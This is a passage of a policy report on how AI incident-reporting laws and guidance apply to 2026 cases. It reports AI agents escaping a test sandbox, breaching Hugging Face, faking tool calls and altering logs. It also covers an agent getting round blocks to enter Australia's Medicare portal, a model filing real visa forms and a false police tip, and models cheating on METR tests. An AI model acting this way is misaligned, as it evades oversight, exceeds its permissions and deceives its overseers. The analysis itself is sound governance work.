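In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, reviewed what leading developers had published about serious incidents. It recorded "No information found" on reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies may still have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had formal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents. Its answer described internal coordination and the ability to withdraw a model quickly, but outsiders could not tell from it when OpenAI would notify an authority or an affected party.

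Anthropic and OpenAI published regular reports about people who misused their models, such as criminals or state-backed groups. Those reports were not designed to cover incidents in which a developer's own agent acted without authorisation, as happened repeatedly in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another, but the reviewers found it unclear how the agreement worked in practice. Z.ai, one of the Chinese developers in the review, reported having a written emergency plan and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

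Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the DSEwiki episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement that no clear standard yet existed for reporting such model behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI introduced a disclosure framework later that month and promised regular anonymised reports.

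Published disclosures leave out much of what an investigator would need. Manifold Security found that disclosures gave the exact model and version for only 12% of the incidents in its ledger, though Ezell and colleagues consider these details a basic part of an incident report. Developers fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. That figure is probably too low, because the ledger includes only disclosed incidents, and incidents with the longest delays are the most likely to be missing.

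*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

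## Which AI incidents must be reported

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. Each law covers only incidents that meet its own definition, so a developer can comply fully without reporting most of its incidents. Many incidents in 2026 fit these definitions poorly because agents exceeded their operators' limits without injuring anyone.

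### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The definition has four categories:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, results in death or bodily injury.
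- Loss of control over a frontier model results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

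The first three categories require actual harm, but in very different amounts. When a developer loses control of an agent, the event is reportable if one person suffers a minor injury, but not if the agent does $900 million of damage and injures nobody, unless the agent also deceived its developer. The theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only when it leads to an injury, and the thief may have had the model for months by then.

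Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. It is still much narrower than the malfunction rule for US medical devices, which covers some near misses.

In California, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, says a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Members of the public may also report, so a company hacked by an AI agent could file its own report. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

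These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals, first due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months according to the National Law Review. These summaries might mention events that were not reportable, but the developers carry out the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

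### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, and the definition sets no minimum monetary value for property harm.

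The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most capable models, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers of these models can meet their duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list such breaches. A provider that follows the Code would therefore report stolen weights even if no one had been injured, while one that relies on the Act alone might argue that it need not.

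EU reports must also contain far more than California's. They cover the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the available evidence, the provider's response and a root cause analysis, which can follow after the initial report. A near miss alone does not require a report, but if a provider has noticed a pattern of near misses probably connected to a serious incident, the report on that incident should describe the pattern.

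### Control incidents in US federal guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of the usual term, AI. SI includes agents that companies already run, so an "SI control incident" can involve a system that does not surpass human intelligence.

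According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The relevant policies and controls are those the operator uses to limit the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

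The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its information. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, and the target may not be a computer. Their examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

This definition does not require injury, deception or a minimum amount of damage, but the guidance is voluntary. The agencies ask developers to meet any legal reporting duties first, then share control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could give developers a reason to follow them even without a legal duty.

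### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI researchers had been testing the offensive cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. They had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents left it without being instructed to. Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examined whether the state laws required OpenAI to report the incident.

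The harm categories do not apply because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The breach may well have been a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury. Only the deception category remains, and each of its elements is open to dispute.

The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to complete a test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena accept that this may count as deceiving the developer. The agents may instead have simply used every means available, and public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. Later evidence makes deception more plausible. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten members of Congress cite an independent review of 26 August. The members say that hundreds of agents had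 secretly organised themselves, faked tool calls and manipulated log files, and that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week.

Under the law, the test is whether the model deceived its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent deceives Hugging Face if it falsifies Hugging Face's logs, and OpenAI if it falsifies records that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The lawmakers' summary does not establish whose logs the agents changed.

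Another obstacle is that the breach happened during an evaluation. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking within a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because nobody designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. The exclusion is sensible because researchers who deliberately test whether a model will deceive them should not have to report each time it does. But a developer could try to stretch "this behavior" to include any attempt to defeat security during a hacking test, which would exempt many of the incidents most likely to occur during testing.

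The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that autonomous hacking makes more serious consequences possible, but so do most improvements in AI capability, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. It is also unclear what baseline the increase should be measured against. The agents probably had the same abilities the day before the breach, so the event may have revealed a risk without increasing it. A regulator could answer that an event "demonstrates" increased risk when it reveals a larger risk than the developer had assumed.

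A breach is reportable only if all these conditions hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer estimates a 70% chance that the agents deceived OpenAI in the legal sense, an 80% chance that the exclusion does not apply, and a 30% chance that the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the three questions are independent, the chance that the breach was reportable is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 17%. A company can therefore conclude that a breach is not reportable even when two of the three conditions probably hold.

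The EU's rules may fit better because the Code of Practice explicitly mentions cyberattacks, and act legal says the Code's duties apply throughout a model's life, not only after release. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the scope of the duty is legally uncertain and argues for interpreting the duty according to its purpose. It adds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

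The federal guidance has the clearest of the three definitions, but it creates no duty to report. The breach was a control incident under that definition because the agents' actions were significant and uninstructed, and they defeated OpenAI's controls. OpenAI had told the agents to hack targets within a test, but it had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

### A deleted database and 20 visa applications

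Most businesses are more likely to experience a smaller incident. Suppose a retailer uses a coding agent built on a frontier model, and the agent deletes the retailer's customer database. Staff restore most of it from a backup, but the retailer loses two days of orders.

The state laws would almost certainly not require a report. Nobody was injured, the loss is far below $1 billion, and an agent that deletes data by mistake has not deceived the developer of its model. If the database belonged to a hospital and the missing records led to a patient's injury, the injury requirement could be met, but someone would still have to decide whether an agent that misused permissions it legitimately held was out of control.

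The duty also falls on the company that trained the model, which may never hear of the deletion. Contracts can make this more likely, because a customer who cannot recover the loss from the provider has less reason to send it a detailed account. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

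In the EU, the deletion would be a serious incident only if it seriously harmed property or someone's rights, and two days of lost orders probably would not meet that standard. Article 73 would apply only if the agent was part of a high-risk system, and a retailer's coding agent usually would not be.

Whether the deletion meets the federal definition of a control incident depends on the agent's instructions, even if the retailer loses the same data. If the retailer had forbidden changes to live data, the deletion would probably be a control incident. If an employee carelessly told the agent to delete everything in a folder that held the database, the agent did what it was told. If an attacker planted the instruction in a file that the agent read, the agencies would also treat the action as instructed.

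A second incident caused even less damage. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

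| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Retailer's deleted database | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Uncertain, through the deception category only | Almost certainly not reportable | Very unlikely to be reportable |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguably reportable as a cyberattack | Reportable only if the harm is serious | Unlikely to be reportable |
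| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Control incident | Depends on the agent's instructions | Control incident if "significant" |

The visa applications show why the word "significant" matters. The agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, but 20 unprocessed forms had almost no effect on the State Department. A developer could reasonably judge the incident by its consequences or by the fact that its model had acted on a live government website for months.

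### Reporting before anyone knows how serious it is

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the state laws is that, under the current definition, a developer must determine whether a breach involved deception or showed catastrophic risk before it owes a report. To make that judgment, an official would need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the models differed from the public versions, and whether there had been earlier warnings. The developer holds most of this information, and a report is supposed to pass it to the government.

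They also argue that harm thresholds yield little new information, since the public would already know about an event that killed dozens of people. This is slightly too strong, because people may know that a power station failed without knowing that an AI agent caused it. A report could establish the cause, but it would come too late to help prevent the first disaster.

The purpose of SB 53 supports a lower reporting threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy while AI is changing too quickly for fixed rules. If few events meet the definition of a reportable incident, reporting will produce little of that evidence.

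Suppose 200 control incidents occur in a year and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of injuring someone. Even if developers detect and report every injury, the chance that the regulator receives no injury reports that year is 0.998^200, or about 67%. The regulator could not then tell from injury reports alone whether there had been 200 incidents or none.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on how much an event could change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Reportable events could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also be reportable. Because the existing state reports are so short, Arnold and Llerena think many more events could qualify for one, with longer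 reports only for a smaller group.

### Volume, trivial reports and reasons not to look

A wider definition could bring in more reports than an agency can read. This has happened at the FDA, which had a backlog of almost 50,000 malfunction reports. Frontier developers have publicly disclosed far fewer incidents than that, and a small agency could read a few hundred short reports a year. But the number of reports could grow quickly if every business that uses an AI agent had to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report most events periodically and send urgent notices only for the most severe. The EU's Code already lets providers group similar incidents.

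Many of the extra reports could also be trivial. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every uninstructed action during a test were reportable, officials could miss an event like the Hugging Face breach among reports like this. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the categories by regulation and drop a type of event once officials understand it well. Until the agency does so, the developer must decide which events are significant, which restores some of the discretion that a lower threshold was meant to remove.

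The most serious objection is that a wider duty would discourage developers from looking for incidents. California's duty begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that does not look has less to report. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it chose to review past agent runs.

Keeping the threshold high does not solve this problem. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. They propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by assessing less. The same reasoning supports a minimum standard for monitoring, because a developer that had to search its logs anyway would gain little by trying not to notice incidents.

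They also suggest letting companies submit anonymised, combined reports. This would reduce the harm companies face for reporting candidly, but analysts could not match anonymous totals with other lists to estimate how many incidents are missing, a drawback the proposal does not discuss. A confidential report that identifies each incident only to the agency would protect the company's reputation and still allow that estimate.

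### Proposals to widen the duty

California may be the first to change its definition of a critical safety incident. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked for recommendations on widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, advocates of stricter regulation wanted the threshold low enough to include the hacking incidents.

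California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November, after consulting a panel of four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting among them. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) adds that the recommendations would shorten the reporting window and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The wider protection could bring in incidents that a company has decided not to report. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) notes that the recommendations are not binding and need legislation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

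Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is hard to prove and arguably does not describe the Hugging Face breach. If California removed the injury requirement but left the term undefined, developers could still dispute whether they had lost control. The federal definition of a control incident avoids part of this problem because it depends on what the agent did and whether anyone had instructed it to.

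The proposal in Congress closest to the state laws is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Department of Commerce would decide which models the Act covers. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists the reportable events, which include unauthorised access to model weights and attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. None of these requires an injury, so the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. The bill also covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack critical infrastructure, so developers would have to report what a model can do even if it has never done it. This goes further than reporting near misses.

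Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, developers could instead face criminal and civil liability if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the bill on 1 October, and it was still a proposal in November.

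This could discourage reporting, because a developer that has reported one hacking incident can hardly deny that it knew its system could hack. The words "had reason to know" reduce the advantage of not knowing, since a court could hold a developer responsible for what a reasonable search would have found. Aviation regulators waive some penalties for people who report their own mistakes, and Congress could add a similar protection.

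*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes another House bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, that would set security standards for AI agents. The ten lawmakers who cited the August review want House leaders to speed up several existing bills. One, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would make developers publish information about training data and algorithms. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, which makes it harder for any of these bills to become law.

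In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force nevertheless said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the disclosure process. Until that process includes a definition of an incident, developers have to guess whether they must report something like 20 stray visa applications.

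SB 53 offers one way for federal standards to become binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal standard breaks California law if it fails to meet it. The October guidance may not qualify, because it mostly asks for voluntary reports.

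The EU's reporting duties are already law, but their interpretation is still in dispute. The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models, which states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also drafted guidelines for high-risk systems on Article 73 that were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

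Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidelines assume each incident is a single event caused by one system. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed up prices by reacting to each other without instructions to coordinate. No single company's system had failed, so it is unclear whether such guidelines would have required any company to report. The draft also gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report, although they may be the first to recognise harm caused by several companies' systems acting together.

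## When the reporting clock starts

Once an incident meets a legal definition, the developer has a limited time to submit a first notice. The clock usually starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Two rules with the same time limit can produce reports months apart if one counts from the incident and the other from its discovery. After the first notice, some rules require updates during the investigation and a final report that gives the cause.

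### Windows in the AI rules

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the reporting windows for California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the reporting stage of the federal guidance. CalMatters reports the change that an expert panel proposed for California in November 2026.

| Rule | First report due | Status |
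|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
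| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | No fixed deadline | Voluntary |
| California panel's proposal | 48 hours | Recommendation only |

Of these rules, the Code requires the most follow-up after the first report. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more but does not require it. California's 24-hour notice goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the Office of Emergency Services.

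A provider that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still show the European Commission that it complies with the AI Act by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the Act as adopted in 2024 gives providers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

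Reporting deadlines of this length are common in older safety law. US drug makers have 15 calendar days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. US companies that make or sell consumer products have 24 hours to report after obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. A 2022 US law gives critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a cyber incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, but this duty doesn't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect.

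### Whose knowledge counts

These rules differ more in what starts the clock than in how long it runs. The most lenient standard is actual knowledge, under which the clock starts when someone responsible for reporting knows that a reportable incident has occurred. SB 53 can be read this way. Its window opens when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident", and the reporting section does not specify whose discovery counts. A developer that knows every fact about an event could still argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide whether the event meets the definition. The dispute over the Hugging Face breach shows that this decision can be difficult.

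The FDA's rule for medical devices is stricter. Under section 803.3 of Title 21, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event when any employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. The employee does not have to work in the complaints department or know that the event is reportable. For 5-day reports about events that call for remedial action, the clock starts only when certain staff become aware, such as managers of technical employees and people whose job is to collect reports.

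Becton Dickinson attributed its late device reports to a review of 2 million old service records. Under this definition, if a technician had recorded a failure that reasonably suggested a reportable malfunction, the 30 days probably began then, and the report would have been overdue long before anyone reviewed the file.

US consumer product rules are the strictest about when the clock starts. The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company would know after examining the available information with due care. A company that is unsure whether to report normally has up to 10 working days to investigate, but it cannot postpone the deadline by leaving complaints unread.

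The three standards give three starting dates in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, so an any-employee rule would start the clock on that day at the latest. An actual-knowledge standard might start it later, after a legal review. The date under a should-have-known standard is harder to settle. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs from 19 June, and the agent ran into repeated blocks and got round them, according to the Prime Minister's account in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A monitor might have flagged that behaviour. But the run was found in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. A regulator could hardly expect staff to have read them all, so it would have to decide what automated search a reasonable developer would have run.

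Automated monitoring also exposes a gap in the any-employee standard. Engadget reports that Anthropic has built tools to detect and block the kinds of behaviour it disclosed in October. If such a tool flags a run and nobody opens the alert, no employee has acquired the information. A should-have-known standard would cover the unread alert, but it would lead to more disputes afterwards about what was reasonable.

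### The reward for not looking

A window that opens at discovery places no limit on the time before discovery. Let T be the number of days between a developer's reviews of its logs and W the length of the window. If incidents occur evenly over time and each review finds all of them, the average wait for discovery is T/2, and a developer that uses its whole window reports after an average of

T/2 + W days.

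If a developer reviews its logs every 90 days and has 15 days to report what it finds, the deadline falls an average of 60 days after the incident. Shortening the reporting window to 2 days reduces that average to 47 days. Keeping the 15-day window but reviewing logs every week reduces it to 18.5 days. A developer that never reviews its logs may never have to report.

Penalties can make this worse. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Suppose two large developers each have ten reportable incidents. One searches its logs, finds all ten and reports two late, which exposes it to fines of up to $2 million. The other doesn't search, so it finds none and misses no deadline. Kodama and Chen point to a partial remedy. In California, a large developer's published safety framework is legally binding, so a developer that promises in it to monitor its agents can be fined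 for failing to do so. However, the developer decides whether to make that promise and how to word it.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI did look for incidents, and Anthropic kept searching after its July review had found three. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search found a fourth in August. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached outside systems in January, so a reporting window that starts at discovery could not have opened until about seven months later. A developer that stopped after the first search would have had one fewer incident to disclose.

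Companies also have reasons apart from reporting law to search for incidents. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* notes that developers disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had found them. This is usually more embarrassing for a company than disclosing an incident first. This pressure to search is weaker when an agent leaves traces only on a private server whose owner has noticed nothing.

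According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code of Practice requires signatories to track serious incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, among other sources. They must also give users and other companies a way to report incidents. But outside sources contain only what outsiders have noticed. Outsiders noticed nothing in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, so the developer's own logs were the only practical place to search.

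The reporting clock can also start too late if it depends on the incident being confirmed. According to TechRadar, Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May that involved its Gemini model. A careful investigation may take that long, but if the clock starts only when the investigation ends, the most complicated incidents will have the latest deadlines.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The Australian government counted 84 days from the American date of the intrusion to 10 September, the Australian date of OpenAI's email. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI's security team had documented the event.

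The state laws would almost certainly not have required a report. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent bypassed an Australian agency's defences, but public accounts do not describe it as deceiving OpenAI. The RAISE Act was also not yet in effect. Illinois shares California's definition, so the length of its reporting window makes no difference.

The EU Code is the most likely to apply because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, it is unclear whether it covers a developer's own agent attacking someone else, and the damage occurred outside the EU. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, but this was an experimental research model. The federal guidance would probably classify the intrusion as a control incident, but it sets no deadline, and the agencies published it five weeks after OpenAI's email.

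OpenAI's disclosure policy, published on 16 September, sets deadlines only for some cases. Information Age quotes an Australian official's email relaying news reports that OpenAI would publish cases "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can protect the victim, because an early announcement could show other attackers where the weakness is, and Services Australia itself wanted OpenAI to say nothing publicly without its agreement. Neither point justifies delaying a private warning to the victim.

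Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the intrusion. If OpenAI had sent its email within 48 hours of 12 August and the agency had reacted as quickly as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks earlier. Because of the delay, anyone else who found the weakness during those weeks could have used it.

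### The false murder tip

According to Philadelphia police, as reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the Anthropic model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Discovery therefore took 72 days, and notifying the police took another 9. Anthropic stopped the automated test only when it discovered the tip, so the same process could have sent other false submissions in the meantime.

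No rule in the table clearly required a report. The tip caused no physical harm, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The EU Code covers serious harm to fundamental rights and might have applied if detectives had pursued an innocent person because of the tip. SB 53's reporting duty covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, which may fall below that threshold. If it does, California encourages a report but doesn't require one, however serious the incident.

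The table below shows whether each developer's first outside notice would have met each deadline, leaving legal doubts aside. It uses 12 August and 28 September as the dates of discovery. Both notices went to the affected party, so neither would count as a report to the authority named in the AI laws.

| Window from discovery | Medicare: due date | Notice on 10 September | Philadelphia: due date | Notice on 7 October |
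|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (SB 53, imminent danger) | 13 August | 28 days late | 29 September | 8 days late |
| 48 hours (California proposal) | 14 August | 27 days late | 30 September | 7 days late |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 15 August | 26 days late | 1 October | 6 days late |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 days late | 3 October | 4 days late |
| 15 days (SB 53; EU Code, other serious harm) | 27 August | 14 days late | 13 October | 6 days early |
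| 30 days (US medical devices) | 11 September | 1 day early | 28 October | 21 days early |

OpenAI would have missed every AI deadline in the table, but a medical device manufacturer with the same dates would have met its deadline by one day. That assumes discovery on 12 August, the latest possible date, and an earlier discovery could have made the manufacturer late too. Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline comfortably.

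The police nevertheless called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Almost 90% of that delay came before discovery. The strictest rule in the table would have shortened the total delay from 81 days to 73.

On 9 October, two days after Anthropic told the police, Trump administration officials said that AI companies now had to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. That requirement would fit both cases better than the state laws do, because it depends on who was affected. As The Business Times reports it, though, the officials set no deadline.

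IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California's November lawsuit against OpenAI makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither claim is for a late report under SB 53. The state may have had several reasons for this choice, but it fits the view that few of those events met SB 53's definition and that no reporting window opened for the rest.

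### Fifteen days or 48 hours

The panel advising Governor Newsom recommended cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding the incidents that developers must report. Neither the Medicare intrusion nor the false tip was likely to be reportable in California, so a shorter deadline alone would not have produced a report about either. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to make "full incident reporting" law.

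Fast reporting matters most when the danger is still present when it is discovered. The weakness in the Medicare portal was still open when it was found, so an earlier warning would have let Services Australia close it sooner. By the time Anthropic found the false tip, the website had long since marked it as spam and Anthropic was stopping the test, so a report on 30 September instead of 7 October would have changed little for the police. SB 53 sets a faster deadline only where someone might die or suffer serious injury, so an unfixed weakness in a government server would usually have to wait for the 15-day report.

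The argument against a 48-hour deadline is that a developer will not know much by then. Its engineers may still be working out which agents were involved and what they accessed, and the people who understand the incident best would have to stop work to write the report. Some early reports would prove to be false alarms. In 2025, NHTSA lengthened its shortest deadline for crash reports.

The Medicare emails suggest that extra time does not guarantee a better first notice. OpenAI had at least 29 days to prepare its message of 10 September, in which it said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI set out what it knew later that month in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays that statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia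 therefore waited a month for a notice that still needed correcting on a point its security staff would have wanted to know immediately.

OpenAI has since accepted the argument for reporting quickly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

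Staged reporting is the usual remedy for thin reports. The first notice only has to give the basic facts, and the developer supplies the rest as it learns more. SB 53's short report would already serve as the first notice. If the EU Code had applied to the Medicare intrusion as a cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 17 August and an update by 14 September. If taking the portal offline on 15 September counts as resolving the incident, the final report would have been due by 14 November. The correction about credentials could have gone into one of the later reports.

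California's law allows developers to amend their incident reports but doesn't require it. If legislators shortened the reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours without changing this, a developer could send three sentences on the second day and lawfully add nothing unless asked. The state would learn of incidents sooner but might know less about them than it does now. Requiring updates and a final report would prevent this, but would give the Office of Emergency Services more to read.

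A 48-hour window would also make the meaning of "discovering" matter more. Developers now have two weeks to determine whether a model deceived them or showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Two days is seldom enough for that, so cautious developers would report on suspicion, while less cautious developers would argue that they had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. The device rule's "reasonably suggests" wording leaves less room for that argument.

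## How long logs and incident files are kept

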